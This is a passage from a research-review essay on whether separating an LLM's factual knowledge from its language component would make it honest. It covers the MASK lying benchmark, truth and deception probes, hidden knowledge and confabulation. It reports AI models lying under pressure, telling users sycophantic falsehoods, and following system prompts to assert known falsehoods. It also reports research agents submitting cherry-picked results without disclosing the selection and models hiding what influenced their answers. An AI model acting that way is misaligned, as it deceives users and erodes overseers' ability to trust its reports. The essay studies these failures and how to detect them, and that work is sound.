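These methods keep only some kinds of knowledge out of the language model. Masking and database lookups both work on facts about named things, because a program can find a name and store the fact in a database row. "Roses are a type of flower" contains no name, so it stays unchanged in a knowledgeless model's training text. So do statements that camels have humps and that dropped glasses break, which is probably why the model kept its common sense. The model therefore retains general facts like these but lacks facts about named things such as Paris. Patients with semantic dementia have almost the opposite problem, since they forget general facts such as that camels have humps.

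Common sense is difficult to put in the database because it is hard to say what the rows would be. Zhao and colleagues contrast the date and place of Napoleon's birth with the general fact that he had a mother who gave birth to him somewhere. The date is useful in a handful of sentences, while the general fact is useful in nearly every sentence about a person's origins. Looking up that kind of knowledge would require a query every few words. The case for keeping word meaning in the model is even clearer, since the model needs it to interpret a question before it can look anything up.

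Looking up a fact takes knowledge. Obviously, one can ask for the population of Paris, but a model has to know that 9-hydroxyrisperidone is a drug to ask anything useful about it. KARLA normally gets a short description of each entity from the database. Without these descriptions, the score on obscure questions fell from 80.6% to 66.4% for the largest model and from 78.6% to 56.0% for the smallest, although the database still contained all the facts. Crespin and colleagues conclude that writing a useful query draws on both linguistic and world knowledge from the model's original training.

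The separation also has practical drawbacks. A knowledgeless model can provide almost no facts about the world if the search fails, and it depends on a second program to mask every name. Lookups add tokens to training and use, and a wrong match puts a wrong fact into an otherwise good sentence. KARLA can look up only the 99 relations it learned, and it predicts ordinary text without lookups less well than a model fine-tuned on that text. In the natively unlearnable model, the designers must decide before training what counts as a source, and in the tests they also specified which article the model should use. DeepSeek's tables barely slow the model down, but they take up 203 gigabytes, 40% of its total size.

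## Testing whether a model says what it knows

If a model stores its facts in a database, an engineer can check its answer about the capital of France against the database entry. Most language models store facts in their weights, so testers need another way to find out what a model represents as true. They can question the model when it has no incentive to lie, or try to read the answer from its internal states. They then give it an incentive to answer differently and check whether it does.

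### Asking with and without pressure

MASK, the benchmark that Ren and colleagues built to separate honesty from accuracy, relies on asking the model questions. Each of its 1,500 examples concerns a question with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5% (it was 11.4%). Each also has a human-written prompt that encourages a false answer. For example, the model may have to continue a draft that already contains a falsehood, or defend a false claim it has just made.

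1. Give the model the pressure prompt and record what it states.
2. Ask about the proposition neutrally three times. If it is a yes-or-no matter, ask two related questions as well.
3. Have another language model reduce each reply to "yes", "no", a number or no clear answer.
4. Count the pressured statement as a lie if the neutral answers are consistent and it contradicts them.

The researchers also labelled 150 examples by hand, and their verdicts matched the automatic ones 86.4% of the time.

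In early 2025, Grok 2 lied in 63% of the examples, GPT-4o in 44.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%. Many replies were evasive, so no model in the main comparison was plainly honest in more than 46% of the examples. Later scores come from Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard, which uses 500 unpublished examples. Its honesty score is the percentage of examples in which the model did not lie.

| Model | Honesty score |
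|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, with thinking | 95.3 |
| Claude Opus 4, with thinking | 87.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with thinking | 82.1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 79.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without thinking | 72.3 |
| o1 | 59.3 |
| GPT-4.5 Preview | 56.9 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 49.7 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 46.8 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored ten points higher on honesty when it thought before answering. More thinking did not change o3-mini's score, so thinking alone evidently doesn't make a model honest.

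All the models in the table date from 2025 or earlier. Anthropic reports that its newer Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than recent Claude models. It more often follows system prompts (standing instructions from whoever deploys the model) to assert claims it knows to be false. A company's newer model can therefore be less honest than its earlier ones, even if those scored well.

The honesty score can make larger models look less honest than smaller ones because it counts a model as not lying when it has no stable belief. Suppose a small model has stable beliefs about 60% of the propositions and a large one has them about 90%, and each lies on half of those. The small model would score 70 and the large one 55. Ren and colleagues found that larger models give consistent neutral answers more often, which could explain part of the drop in honesty they reported as training compute increased.

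The score also covers more than stored knowledge. In 27% of the unpublished examples, the system prompt supplies the fact and encourages the model to hide it from the user. A model that had stored no facts could still fail these examples if it could understand the prompt.

### Lies and failures of retrieval under pressure

A correct answer to a neutral prompt shows that the model can retrieve a fact in a neutral conversation, but not that it retrieved the fact while answering the pressure prompt, which may be long and full of distracting detail. A model that failed to retrieve the fact during the pressure prompt would get the same mark as one that lied.

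Ren and colleagues provide some evidence against this explanation. After GPT-4o had replied under pressure, they asked it whether it had told the truth, in a way meant to remove the pressure. Its answers agreed with the benchmark's verdicts in 83.6% of the clear cases. But a model that failed to retrieve the fact at first and retrieved it later would also report that its earlier statement was false.

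In another, more convincing experiment, they added a system-prompt instruction to be honest, and the honesty scores of two Llama 2 models improved by about 12% and 9%. The instruction supplied no facts, so at least some of the earlier falsehoods probably weren't due to missing knowledge. But part of the gain may have come from more evasive answers, which the score doesn't penalise.

Testers could settle more cases by matching each pressure prompt with a control prompt that has the same length, role and details, but in which the true answer would help the model do its task. If the model answered correctly on the control and incorrectly under pressure, distraction would be an unlikely explanation.

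### Probes for truth

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's internal states. The usual kind takes the vector $h$ from one layer at one token and computes

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b),$$

where $\sigma$ keeps $p$ between 0 and 1. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ until $p$ is high for true statements and low for false ones. If the probe then works on new statements, $h$ must contain something that goes with truth.

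Azaria and Mitchell trained an early classifier of this sort in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023). Marks and Tegmark, in *The Geometry of Truth*, found that a model's states for simple true and false statements separated along a straight line. Burns and colleagues, in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), did without labels. They took a statement and its negation, with probe outputs $p^+$ and $p^-$, and looked for a direction that made

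$$\bigl(p^+ - (1 - p^-)\bigr)^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

small. The first term is small when the two outputs add up to 1, and the second rules out the lazy solution of giving both 0.5. Nothing in the formula mentions truth, however. A direction for "most people would agree with this" would satisfy it about as well, because people who accept a statement usually reject its negation.

Researchers usually score a probe by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random correct answer above a random incorrect one. Guessing gives 0.5. Orgad, Toker and colleagues found in *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024) that a probe's score depends heavily on which token it reads. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", the signal is strongest at "Hartford". On trivia questions answered by a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, a probe at the last token of the reply had an AUC of 0.71, and one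 at the answer itself had 0.85. The best method using only the model's output probabilities reached 0.75.

### Probes on new topics and new lies

A truth probe is only useful for catching lies if it works on material unlike its training data. Orgad and colleagues trained probes on each of ten tasks, including trivia, arithmetic and judging film reviews, and tested them on the others. They counted an AUC of 0.3 as 0.7, reasoning that a reversed signal is still a signal. No score could therefore fall below 0.5, so the fact that most were above it is very weak evidence that the probes generalize. Their comparison with output probabilities is more informative. On a new task, the probes rarely did better than checking the probability the model had assigned to its own answer.

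Some tasks that need similar skills were exceptions. Probes transferred fairly well between tests of factual recall, such as trivia and film roles. This kind of transfer matters most for checking a model's facts.

Deliberate lies are harder to detect. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) tested probes on Llama 3.3 70B. A probe trained on any one of five types of truth worked on the other four but did not detect sycophantic lies, in which a model tells users what they want to hear. A probe trained on all the kinds of data together did well on each kind. The paper concludes that some directions for truth are general.

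That conclusion is true of directions, but it does not show that the model has one general signal for truth. Suppose true and false factual statements lie at $(1, 0)$ and $(-1, 0)$, while honest and sycophantic answers lie at $(0, 1)$ and $(0, -1)$. A probe that reads only the first coordinate fails on sycophancy. A probe that adds the two coordinates works on both, even though the two signals are unrelated. To find a shared signal, researchers need to leave one kind of lie out of the probe's training data and test on it.

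*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* also reports that probes transferred much better between sycophancy and the other types of falsehood in base models than in chat models. Chat training apparently makes a model's internal representation of sycophantic lies less like that of other falsehoods. A probe validated before that training may therefore stop working after it.

A probe's training data can also be too unlike a conversation. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tested eight earlier probes on models playing characters that contradict the facts. It attributes the main differences between the probes to their training data. For example, the original probe of the Marks and Tegmark kind was trained on bare factual statements and can struggle with chat.

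### What a probe may be reading

Several properties go together in ordinary true statements, and a probe may have learned any of them.

| Statement and setting | True | Often said | What the prompt calls for |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The capital of France is Paris", ordinary question | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "The capital of France is Lyon", ordinary question | No | No | No |
| "The capital of France is Paris", model told to lie | Yes | Yes | No |
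| "Lightning never strikes the same place twice", ordinary question | No | Yes | No |
| An obscure fact, ordinary question | Yes | No | Yes |

A probe trained on material like the first two rows could be detecting the property in any of the three columns, and it would score equally well on more such material whichever one it was. It could also be detecting what a typical listener would believe, which would look much like the "often said" column. Distinguishing these possibilities requires items like those in the last three rows.

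*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) examines how truth can be confused with the answer a prompt calls for. If researchers fit a probe only on cases where the model follows its instructions, the probe cannot distinguish the two. It may then fail when they differ, even though another linear probe could still recover the truth from the same internal states. A failed probe is therefore poor evidence that a model has stopped representing the truth.

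The same problem affects probes for deception. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) describes how to reproduce one that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published in 2025. The training data pair an instruction to be honest with an instruction to be deceptive, and every statement that follows is true. Researchers fit the probe to layer 22 of Llama 3.3 and use 1,000 ordinary chat replies to set its alarm threshold. Without false statements in the training data, the probe can't learn to distinguish true statements from false ones. It learns a difference between being told to deceive and being told to be honest, and that difference might be absent when a model lies without being told to.

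Even a probe that identifies true statements perfectly could miss what the model represents as true. Researchers usually take the training labels from a reference work. If a model represents Lyon as the capital of France, the labels still train the probe to treat "Paris" as correct, so it will either fail on that item or find some other cue. One remedy is to train only on facts that the model seems to represent correctly. Another is to change the internal state along the probe's direction and see whether the model's answers change. If they don't, the probe may be detecting information the model doesn't use.

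### Right answers that the model does not give

Probes have produced some of the best evidence that models contain knowledge their answers don't show. Orgad and colleagues ran each trivia question through the Mistral model 30 times and used a probe to select one of the answers. When asked which town in southeast Wales became a World Heritage Site in 2000, the model answered "Caerleon" 29 times and "Blaenavon" once. The probe selected "Blaenavon", which is correct.

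On questions where the model mostly repeated one wrong answer but gave the right one at least once, the probe chose correctly 53% of the time, against 15% for picking one of the 30 replies at random. The 15% figure slightly understates what guessing can achieve, because when there are only two different answers, as for the Welsh town, a coin toss between them would be right half the time. But a coin toss would sharply reduce accuracy on the questions that the model mostly gets right, and the probe still chose correctly on 89% of those, so it must have been using some useful information.

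The probe raised this model's overall accuracy from 63% to 71%. It made no difference for the base version (63% without the probe and 62% with it), so the effect varies a good deal.

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, measured hidden knowledge more systematically. They gave three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters about 1,700 questions on spouses, authors, record labels and manufacturers. They collected 1,000 answers to each question and added the right one if it was missing. A model's knowledge of a fact, by a given scoring method, is

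$$K = \frac{\text{pairs in which the right answer scores higher}}{\text{all pairs of one right and one wrong answer}}.$$

The table shows one question put to Gemma 2, "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" Volvo made the B58 bus, but BMW has an engine of the same name.

| Answer | Correct | Chance of writing it | Chance of calling it true | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | ≈0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
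| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | ≈0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | ≈0 | ≈0 | 0.002 |
| $K$ | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

On average, the probe's $K$ was 40% higher than that of the best method using output probabilities. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had never written it in 1,000 attempts.

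The probe is unlikely to have favoured the added answer just because it was the only candidate the model had not written itself. In the probe's training data, the correct examples were answers that the model gave as its first choice, and the wrong ones came from more random sampling. If anything, the probe should have learned to score improbable answers lower. A more serious concern is that some of the 40% may come from the probe's training on about 2,000 questions about the same four relations, while the methods it beat had no training.

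"Perfect" knowledge here also means only that Gemma's internal states favoured the right answer over the wrong ones, which is weaker than representing it as true. The probe gave the right answer, "Volvo Buses", a probability of only 0.465, so it would have called all six answers wrong if it had judged each separately. The practical gain was also small. Letting the probe choose among the sampled answers raised average accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy reached 32.0% when missing right answers were added to the samples, but a real system would not be given those answers.

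These findings agree with the behavioural tests by Calderon and colleagues, in which models often failed to recall facts they could produce from a passage. They also show that a false answer to a neutral question doesn't establish what a model represents. MASK would treat 29 answers of "Caerleon" as a belief, or very nearly.

### Familiar names and invented answers

Whether a model says that it lacks a fact depends partly on an internal signal that a name is familiar. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for this signal in two Gemma 2 models and a Llama model. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They called a name known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and unknown if it got them all wrong.

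They looked for the signal with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites each vector in the residual stream as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. In all four categories, some directions were active almost only for known names and others almost only for unknown ones. One of the directions for unknown names was active for "Michael Joordan" but not for "Michael Jordan". It was also active for "Turquoise Submarine", an invented Beatles song.

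The researchers then added a direction $d$ to the stream at the name and the end of the question,

$$x' = x + \alpha d.$$

Adding the "unknown" direction made the smaller Gemma model decline nearly all of 100 questions. Adding the "known" direction had a weaker effect on refusals, but it made the model invent details about a non-existent player called Wilson Brown, whom it had previously declined to discuss. The added vectors were about twice as long as the stream vector, which could easily have disrupted the model, so the group added random dictionary directions in the same way as a control. Removing the "unknown" direction from every matrix that writes to the stream made the model decline far less often. The effects were smaller in the larger Gemma model and in Llama.

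The signal also affects recall. The attention heads that fetch facts from a name's position attend to that position less when the name is unfamiliar. Adding the "unknown" direction reduced their attention even to famous names. A model can therefore fail to retrieve a fact it has because it treats the name as unfamiliar.

Anthropic found a similar mechanism in Claude in 2025, according to Sify's *AI Hallucinations Are a Lie*. One set of features holds back an answer, and another, for known names, counteracts the first set. When researchers suppressed the first and activated the second for "Michael Batkin", an invented name, Claude confidently made up an answer.

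In everyday use, these errors probably occur when a name is familiar to the model but the requested fact is not. Suppose a model has read a novelist's name many times but never where the novelist was born. The name triggers the "known" signal, so nothing stops the model from answering, and it completes the sentence with a plausible town. Ferrando and colleagues' definition allows for such cases because it counts a name as known if the model gets just two facts about it right. The result resembles the unchecked false reports of patients who confabulate.

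Asking the model does not reliably reveal this signal. When Ferrando and colleagues asked the smaller Gemma model whether it was sure it knew a name, its answers leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names.

### Three kinds of false statement

A model may produce a false statement because it lacks the relevant knowledge, fails to retrieve it, or retrieves it and contradicts it. The wording can be identical in all three cases, but other tests give different results for each.

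| Test | No knowledge | Not retrieved | Contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral question | Wrong, or no answer | Wrong | Right |
| Source passage or list of choices | No better than guessing | Often right | Right |
| Probe comparing possible answers | No reliable preference | Often prefers the right one | Prefers the right one |
| Honesty instruction added | Still wrong, or no answer | Usually still wrong | Often right |

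A model asked who recorded a song released after its training ended may still name a singer. Testers can use cues to distinguish this kind of guess from a failure to retrieve a fact the model learned. Given four names to choose from, a model that is guessing should be right about a quarter of the time across many such songs. The familiarity signal should also help, since Ferrando and colleagues found that the "unknown" directions were more active for 283 new songs. Testers still can't be certain that a model lacks a fact, because a better cue might bring it out.

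The model's wrong answer about the Welsh town is an example of failed retrieval. Nobody gave the model a reason to say "Caerleon", so the answer was not a lie, and an honesty test that applied pressure would add nothing. The probe chose Blaenavon and one of the model's replies was correct, which suggests that the model had some knowledge of the answer. A multiple-choice version of the question would help check this.

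One of the neutral questions Scale Labs gives as an example is whether living woolly mammoths can be found in the San Diego Zoo. Suppose a model always says no, but tells visitors they can see a living mammoth there when a system prompt instructs it to sell tickets. This is a contradiction, and the model's answers to the neutral question distinguish it from the other two kinds. A control prompt in which the model sells tickets by describing the zoo accurately would help rule out distraction.

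A model may also have learned a falsehood, such as that lightning never strikes the same place twice. It will then give the same wrong answer with or without pressure, and answer related questions consistently. Such a model would be honest but inaccurate. Repeated sampling helps to distinguish a learned falsehood from a guess, because a model that has learned a falsehood would keep giving the same answer. When the Mistral model was asked 30 times who wrote *The Kill List*, it named about 20 different people and gave the right answer, Frederick Forsyth, only once.

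## What a separation would guarantee about honesty

If engineers kept a model's facts in a separate store, testers could look up whether it represents Paris as the capital of France instead of inferring it from neutral questions or probes. The argument that this separation would lead to honest answers has four premises.

1. People can read the knowledge store.
2. Its contents are what the model takes to be true.
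3. The language component gets its facts only from the store.
4. People or programs can check each statement against the store.

If all four hold, a program can catch any statement that contradicts the store and block it before a user sees it. The model might still be just as likely to write "Lyon". The system's honesty would depend entirely on the check, so the guarantee wouldn't cover anything the check misses.

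### Where the premises can fail

A database of facts is easy to read, since anyone can query the row for France and see "Paris". The memory tables in DeepSeek's released model are also separate, but they contain vectors, and reading those would take a probe, whose results are uncertain. Even with a database, the model may not retrieve the row that a tester reads. Zhao and colleagues' lookup models accept the closest match to a query, even if it isn't exact.

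It is harder to show that the store contains what the model takes to be true. Suppose someone changes France's capital in the store to "Lyon" while the weights still favour "Paris". A model that answers "Lyon" passes the check, and only related questions, like those in MASK, could show whether it relies on "Lyon" or "Paris".

A database row also records only what some source stated. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design called Scientist AI that separates claims from facts in the training data. It would convert most text into records of the form "this author claimed x" and reserve plain statements of fact for things like measurements and proofs. The model would then estimate the probability that x is true, and testers could check its answers against that estimate. The paper sets requirements for this conversion but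 doesn't provide an algorithm.

The third premise fails whenever a model answers from its weights. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, measured how often this happens when a model is given the relevant text. They found a value, such as a date, that appeared in both the model's answer and the passages it had been given. They replaced it in the passages with a false value and asked again. If the model repeated the original value, it was answering from memory. The rate ranged from 1.2% of testable claims in a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters to 15.7% in a Llama model with 8 billion. It also depended on how implausible the false value was. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model repeated the original date in 8.5% of cases when the false date was two to five years off, and in 17.6% when it was 120 to 200 years off.

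The four largest models cited passages for 89–100% of the claims they made from memory, about as often as for their other claims. A standard program for judging whether a passage supports a claim did no better than chance at distinguishing the claims made from memory from the others. Searching the cited passage for the number would have worked much better in this experiment, because the researchers had removed the remembered value from every passage. In ordinary use, the model's memory and the passage usually agree, and when they do, neither check can show which one the model used.

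Training models to search for correct answers doesn't seem to make their citations more faithful. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) compared three search agents trained this way with the models they were built from, on four datasets each. The rate of unfaithful citations did not change measurably in eleven of the twelve comparisons, and rose by three points in the other.

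A lookup model that answers from memory does little harm when the store has the relevant row, because the check would still catch a contradiction. Without that row, the check has nothing to compare the answer with.

Checking a statement also requires finding the entry it refers to, since a matching value may belong to a different entry. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) labelled 256 numbers from papers that AI research agents had written about their own experiments. About four in five of the unsupported numbers appeared in the agents' files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. A check that only looked for the number somewhere in the files accepted 87–95% of these misattributed values. The group's own checker also tests whether the words around a number identify the right result. Human annotators could trace 92% of the numbers it certified.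 But it certified only 23% of the numbers it evaluated, and the annotators could also trace most of those it did not certify.

### A birth year in the lookup log

Suppose a lookup model queries (Ada Lovelace, birth year), the database returns 1815, and the model writes "Ada Lovelace was born in 1851". With an ordinary model, testers would have to work out whether it lacked the date, failed to retrieve it or contradicted it. Here the log shows that the model received the correct year immediately before it wrote 1851.

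The log doesn't show whether this was a slip or a lie. The two swapped digits look like a copying error, and it would support this explanation if the model wrote 1815 on most repeated attempts. It would look much more like a lie if the model wrote 1851 only when a prompt told it to argue that Lovelace could not have written her 1843 notes on Charles Babbage's computing machine.

Similar mismatches occur in Zhao and colleagues' published sample outputs. In a biography of the footballer Ko Itakura, one model queried the year he joined his club. The database returned the club's name, Kawasaki Frontale, and the model wrote "2013". It then queried his first match as a starter, received "Uruguay" and wrote "September". A reader can't tell from the log alone whether these dates are right, but can see that the lookups didn't supply them. This supports the group's view that errors in lookup models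 are easy to trace.

A program could compare the log with the text automatically, but the result depends on how strict the comparison is. *ScientistOne* (2026) describes a research system that tags each number in its papers with a line of the experiment log. A verifier accepts a number if it is within 5% of the logged value, and it accepted 627 of 639. This tolerance makes sense for rounded experimental results, but the same rule would accept 1851 as Lovelace's birth year, because it is only 2% larger than the correct year, 1815.

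In *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (Solatorio, 2025), the model tags a number to link it to a retrieved fact, and the program that displays the text checks whether the two match. Each kind of number can have its own matching rule. If years must match exactly and the retrieved birth year for Ada Lovelace is 1815, then 1851 tagged as her birth year can't be marked "verified", whatever else the model writes. Solatorio proves this guarantee, but it is narrow. The program shows untagged numbers without a mark, and it checks only the number, not the words around it. "Ada Lovelace died in 1815" would therefore get the mark if the model had tagged 1815 as her birth year.

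### What the log leaves out

A model can avoid the comparison by not looking anything up. A program could flag any date the model hadn't looked up, but a sentence like "Lovelace was hardly known in her lifetime" would be harder to flag. When Cohen and colleagues gave a search tool to a model with almost no stored facts, it still searched on only 47–56% of questions, depending on the test. An ordinary model searched on 34–41%.

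A report can also mislead even if every statement in it matches the log. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite a study in which research agents ran many near-identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset. The agents mentioned the selection only in passing or not at all. A reader with a log of every run could notice the omission, but a program that checks one sentence at a time would miss it.

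A record of a model's tool calls can confirm its claim that it consulted two sources, but a database of facts can't. *TRACER* (2026) requires a citation to name a particular call, such as the second use of a search tool, and the quoted text to come from that call's output. Such rules can expose an invented search, but they can't confirm that the model "weighed the alternatives carefully", because no tool records that.

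A model's account of its reasons is harder to check. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) asked eleven frontier models the same questions with and without an answer suggested by the user, and told them to name any information their answers depended on. They counted a suggestion as influential if the model gave the suggested answer with it but rarely without it. Nine of the models named an influential suggestion in only 1–31% of cases. GPT-5 mini did so in 71%, but it also named the suggestion in 65% of the cases where the suggestion had made no difference.

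A log would show that the suggestion was in the prompt, but not whether it changed the answer. Testing that requires running the model with and without the suggestion. Zhou and colleagues also used such comparisons as training data, which raised the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model's disclosures from 49% to 86% (guessing gives 50%).

A database can't settle whether Lovelace's notes are beautifully written. If a model praises them to an admirer and dismisses them to a critic, it is probably tailoring at least one answer to please the user, but only someone who saw both conversations would notice.

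Inferences from several facts are a problem because the conclusion may not be in the store. Lovelace was born in 1815 and died in 1852, so from the years alone she could have been 36 or 37 when she died. A checker would have to redo the calculation and recognise that it needs the exact dates. Tracing the answer back to its sources may not help. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) looks for a part of the input that is enough for a model to give the same answer. It notes that for the average of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, that part could be just the 3, which equals the average but is not evidence for it.

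### How separation could make honesty worse

A fluent component cut off from knowledge might produce more convincing falsehoods than a model that stores facts. Patients who confabulate can describe events that never happened as fluently and sincerely as real ones. A language component trained on millions of biographies with the names removed would still learn where a birthplace belongs in the text and how to phrase it, but nothing it learned would contradict a wrong birthplace.

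A model's stored knowledge can conflict with a false source, which helps the model detect the error. In the experiment by Abbas and colleagues, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model often detected the false value. In about a quarter of the cases, it gave both the passage's value and its own stored value, and flagged that the source seemed wrong. The Qwen models with 3 billion parameters or fewer never did this. A model that stored no facts about the subject would have nothing to check the source against, so it would tend to pass on whatever a faulty or malicious source supplied. Even KARLA, a lookup model that keeps its own facts in its weights, usually repeated altered database entries.

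Removing facts can also make a model look more honest than it is. By MASK's definition, a model with no stable belief about the capital of France can't lie about it, even if it names a different city every time. It would get a perfect honesty score on such questions because it is ignorant. Separation also wouldn't undo training that rewards pleasing the user.

A model that depends on visible evidence makes errors easier to catch. When an ordinary model invents a birthplace, nobody can look up where it came from. If the model instead looks up birthplaces in a table, someone can correct a wrong row, and a program can refuse to show a birthplace that has no row. Missing knowledge also does not always lead to invention. Patients with milder semantic dementia sometimes fall silent instead.

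Cohen and colleagues provide some evidence for the reply. With the search tool, the rate of unsupported answers was 8.6–13.2% for their knowledgeless model and 14.9–21.5% for the ordinary one. On TriviaQA, however, the knowledgeless model searched on 49% of questions and scored 61.7%. Unless that score leaves out questions it declined, it must have answered at least a quarter of the other 51% correctly without searching, which is hard to reconcile with its scores of 1–2% on two other tests of recall.

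Whether separation helps therefore depends on the check. A separated model loses its ability to flag a bad source, and users gain little in return unless there is a check, which gives them a record that outsiders can inspect. Engineers could try to keep that ability and gain the record by adding a database to a model that also keeps its facts in its weights, but then the language component would no longer get its facts only from the database.

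### A guarantee and a test result

An honesty guarantee is a justified claim that a model will not assert what it represents as false, under stated conditions. An audit shows only how often it did so on the questions that the auditors asked. Suppose they draw 3,000 questions at random, check every answer and find no failures. If the true failure rate is $p$ and the answers are independent, the chance of such a clean audit is $(1-p)^{3000}$. Setting this to 5% gives

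$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/3000} \approx 0.001.$$

The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 0.1%. If the true rate were any higher, a clean audit would have had less than a 5% chance of happening. This is strong evidence, but a model that answers a million such questions a day could still answer nearly 1,000 of them dishonestly.

*Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Xingyu Zhao, 2026) explains that a bound of this kind assumes that the test questions match the intended use, the trials are independent, the judge is accurate, and the system does not change afterwards. Suppose the auditors had asked 30 questions in 100 wordings each, and the model always got either all the wordings of a question right or all of them wrong. They would have only 30 independent results, and the bound would be about 9.5%. If the judge recognised only half of the failures,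 a bound of 0.1% would become 0.2%.

An audit's questions most need to match the intended use when failures are concentrated on a few inputs. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, varied the names and numbers in school mathematics problems. In one problem about juggling, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's errors occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. An audit without that fraction would have missed most of the failures. Lies might be similarly concentrated, for instance on questions where a customer hopes for a particular answer, and 3,000 neutral questions about capitals would not reveal them. An audit can also overrepresent the inputs that provoke lies. MASK uses pressure to provoke them, so its scores do not estimate how often a model lies to ordinary users.

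Showing that a failure rate is very low requires a very large audit. To put the upper bound on the rate at one in 100,000, auditors would need about 300,000 answers without a failure. Kim and colleagues reduce the number of runs needed by testing failure-prone inputs more often and then correcting the estimate for this. For one model and problem, they needed 156 times fewer runs for the same precision. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) measures how likely each test prompt is to produce bad behaviour, even if that probability is tiny, and then extrapolates to the worst prompt in a much larger set. These forecasts can be sensitive to the choice of test prompts.

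A guarantee needs a reason why failures can't happen, or can happen only rarely. Solatorio's proof gives such a reason for marked numbers, but nobody has one for a model's honesty in general. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines what developers would have to show for a model trained by debating another model in front of a judge.

1. Training has brought the model close to the best possible play.
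2. A model that plays this well makes mistakes in at most a small share of cases.
3. Continued training keeps that share small while the model is in use.
4. That many mistakes could not cause unacceptable harm.

The group does not think anyone can yet make a strong argument on this basis. One obstacle is that a model might avoid trying certain winning arguments during training, so that training never reinforces them.

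Bengio and colleagues prove a bound for Scientist AI, but it rests on assumptions that they argue for rather than test. They call a model honest if its predictions are calibrated and do not depend on what effects they would have, so an honest model can still be mistaken. The probability that training produces a dangerous model is at most

$$C \times R.$$

Here $R$ is the largest share of dangerous models at any level of training error, before training favours some models over others. $C$ is a limit on how much training can multiply that share. If $R$ were one in a million and $C$ were 100, the probability would be at most one in 10,000. The theorem is about harms that require many coordinated errors or very large ones, so it does not rule out an isolated lie, such as one about a capital city.

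Neither argument requires a model to separate its facts from its language. Scientist AI would instead have to express its reasoning as explicit statements with probabilities, which people could inspect. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that its internal states might still contain beliefs that never appear in those statements. A separate fact store has the same limit, because people can read the facts in it but not whatever else the weights represent.
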